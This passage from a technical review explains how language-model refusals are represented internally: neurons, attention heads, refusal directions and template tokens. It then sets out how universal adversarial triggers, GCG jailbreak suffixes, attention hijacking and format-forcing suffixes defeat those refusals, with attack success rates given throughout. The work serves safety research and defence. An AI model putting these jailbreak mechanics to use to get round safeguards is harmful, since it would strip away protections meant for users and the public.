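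The researchers also searched 20,000 texts for the passages that activated each neuron most. In four of the Qwen3 models, these were mainly sexual or age-restricted material. In Llama-3.1-70B, they were descriptions of people organising crimes together. Several neurons had activity of the opposite sign on warnings and disclaimers. The term "refusal neuron" therefore describes what happens when someone changes the neuron, while its ordinary activity seems closer to a signal that the subject is restricted.

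### Small groups of heads, neurons and weights

Attention heads give a similar picture at a larger scale. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored each head by how much of its output lay along the refusal direction:

s = |O · r| / ‖r‖,

where O is the head's output at the last token of the prompt. They then blocked the highest-scoring heads in four older Llama and Qwen models. With 50 blocked, about 5% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, that model gave step-by-step instructions for something that it had refused to explain. Many of the same heads ranked highest for all 50 harmful prompts they tried on Llama-2, and most of these were in the middle and upper layers.

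This is harder to read as a count of the heads responsible for refusal for two reasons. First, the score ignores sign, so a head that reduces refusal can rank as highly as one that increases it. Second, blocking many heads damages the model in other ways. With 200 heads blocked, 46% of the original Qwen-7B's replies began with an apology for not understanding the request.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that suppressing a few heads in the early layers was enough to make a model behave like a jailbroken one. They identified heads by their response to attacks, whereas Huang and colleagues started from the refusal direction, so the two methods may pick out different components. Still, if refusal had a single well-defined location, one method should not place it in the early layers and the other in the upper ones.

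Most neuron studies involve more than one neuron. Kazemi and colleagues report that one team made models unsafe by removing about 3% of neurons. They also report that another team's method, NeuroStrike, removed fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in selected layers and had an average success rate of 76.9% on more than 20 models.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, tested how much neuron activity must be restored to make a model safe, rather than how little must be removed to make it unsafe. Kazemi and colleagues report that restoring the activity of about 5% of neurons recovered more than 90% of the safety behaviour. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, 5% would be roughly 23,000. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on these neurons' activity at the last token of the prompt, and it predicted with 79.4%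 accuracy whether the reply would be harmful.

Other researchers look for "safety regions", subsets of the weights that contain most of the safety behaviour. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) lists six such studies. Finding a safety region would be useful because fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken refusals, and a developer who knew the region could try to protect it. However, a simple edit to the weights is not always confined to one region. The edit by Arditi and colleagues removes a single direction by changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

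### Why the template matters

The model always reads the same template tokens just before it replies. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed that safety training attaches refusal to these positions. They tested this on six Gemma-2, Llama and Mistral models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

When a request was harmful, many attention heads at the last position before the reply gave more weight to the template and less to the request. In one example from Llama-3-8B, a head that focused on the word "tea" in a harmless question focused on the template's role label in a harmful one.

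Attention weights alone don't show what a model relies on, so the researchers also swapped information between requests. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length. While the model processed the harmful request, they replaced the information that its heads take from certain positions with the corresponding information from the harmless one. They made the swap either at the positions of the request or at those of the template, and measured the effect as

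(score after the swap − score on the harmful request) / (score on the harmless request − score on the harmful request),

where the score estimates how likely the model is to comply. A result of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and 1 means that the model treated the harmful request like the harmless one.

Swapping the template information in a small number of heads had a much larger effect than swapping the request information, and in most models the gap remained wide even after swaps in hundreds of heads. The information originally comes from the request, but by the time the model is ready to reply, earlier layers have copied the relevant parts into the template positions, and the last position mainly reads that copy.

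Leong and colleagues then altered the template information while the models wrote replies to harmful requests. This worked about as well as three established text-based jailbreaks, or better. It was much more effective on the two Llama-3 models, which had resisted some of those jailbreaks. A user can't make this change because it requires access to the model's internal values.

They also examined how two automated text attacks affect these positions in Llama-3-8B. One adds machine-generated suffixes, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request. When an attack succeeded, the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests was weaker at every template position. When an attack failed, the signal began low at the later positions but rose in the middle layers, almost to the level for an undisguised harmful request. Comparing successful with failed attacks is more informative than comparing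 attacks with plain requests, because both groups contain unusual text but only one got past the refusal.

The signal is still useful after the reply has begun. Leong and colleagues used it to monitor replies as Llama-3-8B wrote them and strengthened it whenever harmful content appeared, which cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 56.6% to 16.2%. So the model's internal vectors reflect harmful content in the middle of a reply, but the model usually doesn't stop unless the signal is strengthened. This fits the finding that harmful openings are effective, since refusal is usually triggered before the reply starts.

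Leong and colleagues suggest that different training data or methods may have kept some models from depending on their templates in this way.

### Several directions to the same refusal

If many different directions can switch refusal on and off, the one that Arditi and colleagues found may be just one example. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as *Minionese* (2026) summarises their work, used gradients to search for such directions and found whole families of them. The families form cones. If b₁ to b_k are the edges of a cone, every direction in it has the form

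a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_k b_k, with no a below zero.

A cone with two or more edges contains infinitely many directions, each of which can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions at right angles may still interact through the network's nonlinear parts, so geometry alone can't show that two mechanisms are separate.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), by Joad and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion by comparing reasons for refusing, such as a request being unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's ability. Joad and colleagues calculated a direction for each of 11 types of refusal and found that the directions differed, with safety-related ones closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. When they removed directions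 instead, several components of refusal remained.

Geometry shows how both results can be true. Suppose two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A push of length 1 along one also moves the vector 0.8 along the other, so adding either has a similar effect. But removing one leaves √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, of the other's length, which may still be enough to cause some refusals. Joad and colleagues attribute their results to a shared core of features that produces every type of refusal, with additional features that shape the style of each.

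The single neuron is only loosely connected to the refusal direction. In two of the seven models, the neuron that Kazemi and colleagues chose also had the output vector closest to the refusal direction of any neuron in its layer. This is strong evidence of a connection, because the researchers found the neuron and the direction by different methods. But the cosine similarities were only 0.19 and 0.17, which are much higher than chance would produce but still mean that most of the neuron's output lies in other directions.

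### Recognising harm without refusing

Researchers who compare harmful requests with harmless ones can't easily tell whether they have found a signal for harm or a signal for refusal, because the harmful requests are also the ones that the model refuses.

*Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that tested judges with blank answers, extracted one direction for harmfulness at the request itself and another for refusal at the template tokens after it. They showed by experiment that the two directions have separate effects. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappeared while the model still represented the request as harmful.

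Yin and colleagues found a similar division among heads. Successful jailbreaks suppressed certain heads in the early layers, while other heads in the middle layers kept responding to the harmful content. Suppressing the early heads was enough to make the model answer requests it normally refused. Removing the middle-layer heads greatly weakened the internal signal of harm. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* also reports that the surviving signal can be used to detect attacks without further training.

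This seems to contradict Leong and colleagues, who found that successful attacks weakened what they call harmfulness features. But they measured these features by comparing harmful requests that models refuse with harmless ones that they answer, and they did so at the template positions, where the refusal signal should appear according to Zhao and colleagues. Leong and colleagues may therefore have measured refusal, or a mixture of refusal and harm. If so, both results fit the view that a successful attack can stop recognition of harm from leading to refusal, without weakening the recognition itself.

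To prevent a refusal, a space at the end of a template would only have to stop a signal already present in the model from affecting the first words of the reply. It would not have to hide the meaning of the request from the model.

### How training changes the arrangement

Most of these studies examine finished models, whose developers trained them in different ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead took the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

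The refusal direction depended on the training method. In every model, the directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. The researchers then replaced the outputs of individual components to see which affected refusal most. The table shows the results for Llama and Gemma, and attack success on two sets of harmful prompts.

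| Model and training | Components with the main effects | WildJailbreak success | StrongREJECT success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supervised | One attention head | 47.8% | 34.3% |
| Llama, with reasoning | One MLP | 45.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama, ORPO | Spread over several MLPs | 21.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemma, supervised | Spread fairly evenly | 44.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | A few MLPs | 38.6% | 7.9% |
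| Gemma, ORPO | Spread fairly evenly | 3.4% | 0.0% |

In Qwen, MLPs had the main effects under all three methods.

Gemma's results don't support the idea that concentration makes refusals fragile. Its supervised and ORPO versions both had evenly spread effects, but attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 44.2% of the time on one and 3.4% on the other. The version trained with reasoning was more concentrated than the supervised version and still resisted both sets of attacks better. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem say supervised models are weak against role-play and similar attacks because effects are concentrated in attention heads, but their own measurements of Gemma don't show such a concentration.

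The main head in the supervised Llama model also worked against refusal. Its importance means that it strongly influences whether the model refuses, not that it produces the refusals.

The comparison has some limits. ORPO used 11,179 prompts, whereas the other two methods used 20,000 that included many harmless ones, so some of the differences may come from the data. All the models were similar in size, and the study left out reinforcement learning methods that generate new replies during training. The same Gemma model also switched from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts between two runs under matched conditions. Even so, the study is good evidence that neither the architecture nor safety training in general determines how refusal is arranged inside a model.

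### What an off switch shows

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that individual neurons mediate safety and that it is "not robustly distributed across model weights". Their experiment shows that strongly changing one neuron's activation is enough to prevent refusals in these seven models, but not that the neuron contains whatever lets the model refuse.

As a precaution, Arditi and colleagues excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers, because a direction near the output might simply correspond to a word such as "I". Preventing a model from writing "I" would stop many refusals, since many of them begin that way, but it would not show that the model's ability to recognise and decline dangerous requests is stored in that word.

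Kazemi and colleagues found three neurons in Qwen3-14B, each in a different layer, and pushing any one of them was enough to bypass refusal in their validation tests. If each neuron could produce refusals by itself, the other two should have kept producing them when one was pushed. The three may be successive steps in one process, or a strong enough push at any of several points may overwhelm the rest of the network, but in either case refusal is not stored in a single neuron.

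The same applies to edits that switch a behaviour on. Adding the refusal direction made Gemma refuse to discuss yoga, so the direction can trigger a refusal without any judgement that the request is harmful. Kazemi and colleagues amplified single neurons in three Qwen3 models, which then produced suicide-related content in response to requests such as one for a poem about the ocean. They argue that these neurons encode the harmful knowledge itself, but a neuron could steer a poem towards a subject without encoding knowledge of it.

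Gentler and more varied tests would give better evidence about where refusal is stored. One test would set a neuron to the value it usually takes on harmless requests, instead of pushing it far beyond its normal range. If the model then stopped refusing, that would show that refusal depends on the neuron's normal activity. Another test would transfer a component's activity into a model without safety training and check whether that model began to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The restoration experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to this second test, and it needed about 5% of the neurons.

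A component with a strong measured effect may still be a poor place to intervene. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tried to make the reasoning-trained Gemma safer by pushing it along the refusal direction. Attack success fell by 5.8 percentage points when they did this in the layers with the strongest measured effects, and by 18.8 points when they did it in the layers where the refusal direction was largest.

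### Connecting internal edits to small inputs

An outside user can only supply tokens, which may not produce the internal change that a researcher can make directly. Safeguards that resist text attacks could therefore still be easy to disable by altering the model's internal values. In the template experiment, for example, altering internal values was much more effective than text attacks against the edited Llama-3 models.

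Several studies have measured how text affects the parts of the network involved in refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix weakened the refusal direction in one small model. Huang and colleagues added up the scores of the eight most important heads in Llama-2 and found lower totals for jailbreak prompts than for plain harmful requests, although one type of attack raised the score of one of those heads while lowering the total. Yin and colleagues traced the suppression of their early-layer heads to the attack's own tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studies a more ordinary change, requiring a model to answer with a single letter, and measures how closely the model's internal vector for a question aligns with the refusal direction.

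These measurements show internal changes that accompany a jailbreak, but they don't establish that the changes cause it. The missing test is to keep the attacker's text, restore the affected component to its value under the plain request, and see whether the refusal returns. The opposite test would keep the plain request and give the component its value under the attack. Leong and colleagues' monitoring experiment partly resembles the restoration test, but a strong enough push towards refusal might stop an attack however it worked. The restored value should therefore be no larger than the one under the plain request. A change of the same length that fails to break the refusal would be a useful comparison.

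The one-space attack on Vicuna would suit such a test well, because only one token differs. Lin and colleagues measured how the space changed the model's next-token predictions but didn't examine the refusal direction. The space comes after the usual template, so the refusal signal may still be present at the earlier template tokens but not reach the new last position. Alternatively, the signal may reach that position at full strength, and the model may continue with a number anyway. Measuring the signal at the added space would help distinguish these explanations, and restoring it there would show whether its loss was the cause.

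## Short strings that work on many requests

The added space defeated Vicuna's safeguards on all 100 harmful requests in the test, so its effect can't have depended much on what each request asked for. Several years earlier, researchers had found short strings that made text classifiers fail in the same way on many different inputs. Such strings are called universal triggers. The early ones worked on models with no safety training, so at least part of the weakness existed before models were trained to refuse requests.

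### One letter in a news story

The search method behind most of this work began with changes to single letters. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that reads news stories letter by letter and labels each one as world, sports, business, or science and technology. In a story about the hundredth birthday of the township of Soweto, changing the last letter of "mood" switched the label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

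Trying every letter at every position would take thousands of runs of the classifier. HotFlip estimates the effect of all these swaps from one run and one gradient computation. The classifier receives each character as a list of zeros with a single one marking the letter, so replacing letter a with letter b switches one entry off and another on. If J is the classifier's loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability, then

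change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two letters at that position. The attacker makes the swap with the largest estimate and repeats the process if necessary.

The attack typically had to change more than one letter. When it could change up to 10% of the characters, it produced a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. When any confidence above 50% was enough, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200 characters. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

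The classifier builds its internal vector for a word from the word's letters, so a misspelling can land close to a different word. One wrong letter in "local", for example, moved it close to "moral". Swapping whole words was much harder under strict rules for preserving the meaning. On a word-based classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues could change the label of only 2% of the correctly labelled reviews with one or two swaps. Xu and colleagues later did far better by swapping a single word, but they used different rules for acceptable swaps.

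### One word for a whole dataset

HotFlip needs a new search for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, adapted its gradient estimate to find one string for a whole dataset. They looked for the string t that minimises

E_x [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ],

where x is an input from the dataset, f(t; x) is the model's output when t comes before x, ỹ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and L is a loss that is small when the model gives that answer. E_x means the average over all inputs. Because of this average, a word that fools the model on one text gains little, and the search favours words that push most inputs the same way.

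Longer triggers worked better. On positive film reviews, a sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 46% with one added word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten. The researchers had banned words that express sentiment, so the triggers didn't work simply by adding criticism of the film.

A single word did even more damage to models of natural language inference, which read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When Wallace and colleagues put a common negative pronoun in front of the second sentence, accuracy on implied sentences fell from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three models, including one they hadn't used in the search. A negative word can change a sentence's meaning, but an ordinary noun for a sporting contest also cut accuracy below 1%.

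The cause lay largely in the training data, a collection of sentence pairs called SNLI. For each word in the second sentences, the researchers calculated its pointwise mutual information with each label,

PMI = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ],

which is high when the word and the label occur together more often than chance would predict. The negative pronoun ranked at the top. They then skipped the gradient search and simply tried three words that ranked highest for contradiction. Each cut one model's accuracy on implied sentences to below 4%, although one of the words just means television. Counting words in the training data was therefore enough to find an attack.

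Triggers rarely made a model answer that the first sentence implied the second. The researchers suspect that models give this answer when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed string can't share words with every first sentence. A universal trigger can only use a cue that works the same way for all inputs.

In the question-answering tests, the researchers put a trigger containing a false answer before the paragraph that the model had to search. The model gave that answer to 48.3% of "who" questions, 46.7% of "where" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. (The paper's abstract gives 72% for "why", but that figure comes from a shortened trigger on a different model.) Other false answers of the same type worked about as well in the same trigger. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the success rate rose to 96% for "why" and 100%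 for the other three. The model apparently selected a phrase by its type and the words around it, and made little use of the rest of the question. Word counts explained less here, since triggers built from words that often surround real answers did only slightly better than the false answer alone.

The last target was GPT-2, a base model that continues text. A trigger of six tokens led its smallest version to write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. One of the tokens named a racial group, but that token alone produced such text in only 2 of 100 samples. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse, so the trigger only had to steer the text towards a subject.

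Many of these strings were nonsense that a person or a filter could spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that triggers for classifiers can look natural to human readers.

### Questions cut down to one word

An earlier experiment had also suggested that these models use only a small part of their input. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They defined the importance of word i as

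f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i),

where f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer y. They call this procedure input reduction.

A model correctly answered a question about what Nikola Tesla had spent John Jacob Astor's money on, and it gave the same answer when researchers cut the question to the word "did". Its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the researchers could cut questions about paragraphs or pictures to 2.3 words, and the second sentence of an inference pair to 1.5, while leaving the paragraph, picture or first sentence intact. People scored 31.7% on the shortened questions about paragraphs, compared with 80.6% on the full ones. They had almost no preference for the shortened questions over ones from which the researchers had deleted words at random.

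If "did" produces the same answer as the full question, the model didn't need most of the question's wording and must have relied on the paragraph and a few surface cues. This helps explain universal triggers, which only have to supply or outweigh those few cues, however long the input is.

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence instead. Nobody had trained the models to be unsure about broken questions, so they stayed confident when they should have had no answer. For questions about a paragraph, training the models to be less certain on shortened inputs raised the average length of the reduced question from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy. On inference, the length rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 words. Overconfidence therefore seems to be part of the cause, and the models may also rely on surface cues.

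### An agreeable opening as the target

A chat model has no label to flip, so an attacker who wants one string for many requests needs some other common target. The harmful answer itself won't do. It is different for every request, and many different answers to the same request would count as success. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, chose the start of the reply instead. Their method, GCG, searches for a suffix that makes the model begin by agreeing and restating the request. If the desired opening consists of tokens y_1 to y_H, the loss is

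L = − Σ_i log p(y_i | request, suffix, y_1, …, y_{i−1}).

Like HotFlip, GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements and then tests them on the model. To find a universal suffix, it adds the losses for many requests.

The opening has to restate the request. If a single agreeable word were enough, the search could settle on a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The model would begin its reply with the agreeable word but do nothing harmful.

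This objective favours strings that work across many requests because the agreeable openings all follow one pattern, and most refusals follow another. A suffix can make the agreeable pattern more likely than the refusing one without containing any information about burglary or fraud, because the request supplies the subject. Once the model has begun an agreeable answer, it tends to continue it.

Zou and colleagues used their search method, GCG, to build one suffix from 25 requests, then tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they searched for a separate suffix for each request on Llama-2, only 56% succeeded. The search for the shared suffix used many requests at once, and so more computation, but the result still shows that a string needn't be tailored to its request. The search method mattered as well as the objective. AutoPrompt,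 an older method, did as well as GCG on Vicuna with the same objective but reached only 35% on Llama-2.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined directly what makes a suffix carry over. For each of four small or older models, they built 10,000 suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tested them on the other requests. One might expect a suffix to work best on requests similar to the one it was built for, but similarity in meaning explained at most 5% of the variation in success. A better predictor was how far the suffix moved the model's internal vector away from refusal,

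push = a·r − a_s·r,

where r is the refusal direction, and a and a_s are the vectors without and with the suffix. Requests whose vectors were less aligned with r to begin with were also easier targets. Some suffixes even failed on the request they were built for and worked on others. All this fits the idea of a refusal gap, in which success depends on the size of the push and the distance it has to cover.

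### How a suffix crowds out the request

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B with no suffix, with one adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. They measured the refusal signal inside the model at the last token before the reply. The signal stayed high with random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level for harmless requests.

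The researchers then examined the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads usually take their information from the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution fell sharply. Random suffixes did not have this effect, so extra text alone does not explain it, but the experiment covers only one adversarial suffix and one small model. Yin and colleagues report that the refusal direction remains robustly active in the middle layers, so attacks may not always weaken it in the same way.

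As in the mathematical argument about the added space, tokens with high attention scores take weight away from all the others. If Z is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the existing tokens, and Z_s is the sum for the added tokens, every existing token's weight becomes

new weight = old weight × Z / (Z + Z_s).

If Z_s is three times Z, the request keeps only a quarter of its former share.

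Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this mechanism on a much larger scale. They used GCG to build 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each from a single harmful request, and combined them with 741 requests. They defined a suffix's universality as the share of those requests it worked on. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

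In their first causal test, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one other part of the text at a time. Blocking the path to the template tokens just before the reply made almost all the attacks fail, while blocking other paths only occasionally stopped an attack. The suffix appears to do more than supply an agreeable first word. Even when the researchers wrote an agreeable opening into the reply themselves, blocking the path to the template tokens still stopped most attacks for the majority of suffixes.

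The researchers also ran the reverse test, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request. They kept the text of the failed attack but gave its template tokens the attention output from the successful one. The model then complied in most cases. This is close to the test that was missing from studies of the refusal direction, and it shows that the attention output at the template tokens is usually enough to produce the jailbreak. It doesn't show that the jailbreak depends on a change in the refusal direction, because the transplanted output contains much else.

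To measure how much of that output comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated

dominance = (Y_suffix · Y) / ‖Y‖²,

where Y is the total attention output at the last template token and Y_suffix is the suffix's contribution to it. If Y is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), its dominance is 12/16, or 0.75. GCG suffixes had over one and a half times the dominance of other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak. The researchers call this hijacking. Handwritten attacks evidently manage without such extreme dominance, so hijacking can't explain jailbreaks in general.

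More universal suffixes tended to hijack more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in one of the later layers. The pattern also held among attacks that the model refused, so it wasn't just a by-product of success. Rewarding hijacking during the search raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Weakening a small set of the strongest attention links cut the success rate of GCG attacks on Gemma from 60.0% to 9.3%. The moderate correlation and the small gain on Qwen suggest that other properties of a suffix matter too.

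*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that certain tokens in an adversarial suffix strongly influenced refusal and also affected the internal features associated with it. GCG was ineffective on both models in the study, so the researchers used suffixes from an existing collection instead.

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) searched for five tokens that, placed before a request, would draw certain attention heads away from the system prompt. This turned refusals into compliance on 36% of 200 harmful requests with Mistral-7B and 30% with Llama-3-8B, but only 1% with Gemma-2-9B. Switching off up to 20 of the heads that normally attend most to the system prompt reversed at most one refusal in each model. The researchers conclude that the network can compensate for a missing head but not for a misdirected one.

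That is possible, but the two results may concern different heads. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by their attention to the system prompt, which need not reflect how much they matter for refusal. Huang and colleagues did make Llama-3-8B comply by blocking heads, but they blocked more of them and ranked them by each head's output along the refusal direction. The five tokens may also have worked through another part of the network. Ben-Tov's blocking test is stronger evidence because it left the attacker's text in place and removed only its influence on particular tokens.

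### Harmless formats that break refusal

A suffix can come from a search that doesn't target harmful replies. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that tested judges with blank answers, had a model rewrite the answers to 1,000 ordinary requests as either poems or a series of points, and removed anything harmful. For each style, they searched for a suffix that made a model answer in that style, and added it to 520 harmful requests. Some suffixes were text, and others were vectors fed straight into the model, which a user couldn't type.

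| Model | Kind of suffix | Success with points | Success with poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Text | 67.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Vectors | 99.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Vectors | 93.6% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Text | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Vectors | 98.1% | 89.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Vectors | 98.4% | 91.8% |

On harmless requests, the two text suffixes for Llama-2 were about equally good at producing their styles, scoring 87.0% for points and 88.4% for poems. Strong control over style is therefore not enough to defeat a well-trained model's refusals.

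Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how much each suffix dominates the model's final internal state. With the vector suffix for points, Llama-2's final state correlated more strongly with the state for the suffix alone (0.78) than with the state for the request alone (0.47). With the vector suffix for poems, it correlated more strongly with the request (0.95) than with the suffix (0.54). This agrees with the findings on hijacking, but it doesn't explain why the suffix for points dominates more than the one for poems.

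The first token may be the reason. The sample answers in points begin with a number, so a suffix that produces this style also makes the reply start with a number instead of an apology. The space on Vicuna seems to have worked similarly, by leading the model into a numbered list. A poem can begin with almost any word, which leaves more room for a refusal. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because it never varied the first token separately from the rest of the format.

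Fine-tuning produced the same contrast without any suffix. GPT-4o complied with 72.7% of harmful requests after training on the harmless answers in points, 4.9% after training on the poems, and 0.5% after training on a random set of ordinary answers. A tendency to answer in points can evidently override refusal whether a suffix or fine-tuning produces it.

The researchers also found recognisable styles in suffixes built from harmful examples. One such suffix made the answers to more than half of a set of harmless requests resemble BASIC programs, and it defeated refusals about 90% of the time. Some suffixes had no style that people could identify, so an unusual format may be one of several ways to displace a refusal.

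### What changed when models learned to refuse

The searches for the 2019 triggers and for chat-model suffixes are nearly the same. Both combine a loss over many inputs, use gradients to choose tokens, and find strings that act on something those inputs share. In the inference models, the shared element was an accidental link between a word and a label in the training data. In chat models, it is largely the refusal. Safety training teaches a model to answer thousands of different requests with a few similar openings, so an attacker has a single target.

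The attacker's task also became harder in one respect. An attack on an inference model succeeds once the model gives the wrong label, but a model that opens its reply agreeably can still refuse, as Gemma did in some of the GCG attacks. The suffix must also leave enough of the request intact for the model to answer it, while the trigger for GPT-2 could impose its own subject. These differences may partly explain why one word was enough for an inference model, while the GCG suffixes had about 20 tokens.

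The source of the weakness is also less clear in chat models. Wallace and colleagues could predict some of their triggers by counting words in a dataset. Studies of suffixes can trace the effect through the network, but they don't provide a comparable way to predict working suffixes from the training data. The numbered list comes closest to being predictable, because we can see its link with helpful answers in ordinary chatbot replies.

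Universal triggers also work on a new kind of classifier. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial language model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and never writes a reply. Standard instructions to ignore the question or give a different answer changed none of its correct decisions. But a short suffix built from ten documents flipped its decisions on an average of 43% of new documents of the same kind, even though the suffix couldn't contain words naming the question's subject. This shows that one short string can work on many inputs without suppressing an apology or giving the model an opening to complete, since Jev writes neither.

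## What small perturbations of images explain and what they do not

Image classifiers showed a similar weakness years before chat models did. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the network AlexNet labelled correctly and changed their pixels so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph in their printed examples an ostrich. Researchers call such pictures adversarial images, and work on them has produced several explanations that might also apply to a one-token jailbreak.

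### Three measures of a small change

A colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give picture x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖ is the total distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Finding the exact minimum for a neural network is too hard, so the researchers used an optimisation method that approximates it. Across 64 photographs, the typical change to a value was 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

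Other researchers count the pixels that change, or limit how much any one value can change. These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a large change to one pixel is smaller than a slight change to all 1,024 by the first measure, but larger by the second.

| Change | Pixels changed | Total distance | Largest change to a value |
|---|---|---|---|
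| One black pixel turned white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every value moved by 1/255 | 1,024 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

The white dot is about a thousand times smaller if we count pixels, but eight times larger in total distance.

The size of a change to an image doesn't alone determine how much it affects a classifier. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes designed to fool a particular classifier, at about a sixteenth of that strength, reduced its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never did. The researchers suggested that adversarial images lie in small "pockets" that random changes rarely reach.

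### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that doesn't need pockets. A linear classifier multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i and adds the results to get a score. If an attacker adds a change η_i to each value, the new score is

Σ w_i (x_i + η_i) = Σ w_i x_i + Σ w_i η_i.

Suppose that no value may change by more than ε. The attacker does best by raising each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. Every term in the last sum is then positive, and

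change in score = ε × Σ |w_i| = ε × m × n,

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each change stays the same as the picture gets larger, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A standard input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight has a size of 0.01 and every value moves by 1/255, the smallest step in the file, the score changes by

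(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two labels, this multiplies the odds by about 365. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, they would typically move the score by only ε × m × √n, about 0.015. This is why strong noise can do less harm than a faint pattern.

Deep networks aren't linear, but designers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss J, which measures how much each value affects the error:

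η = ε × sign(∇_x J).

This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation. It made a deep network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers, although people could still read them. A linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s, for which the calculation is exact, had its error rate rise from 1.6% to 99%.

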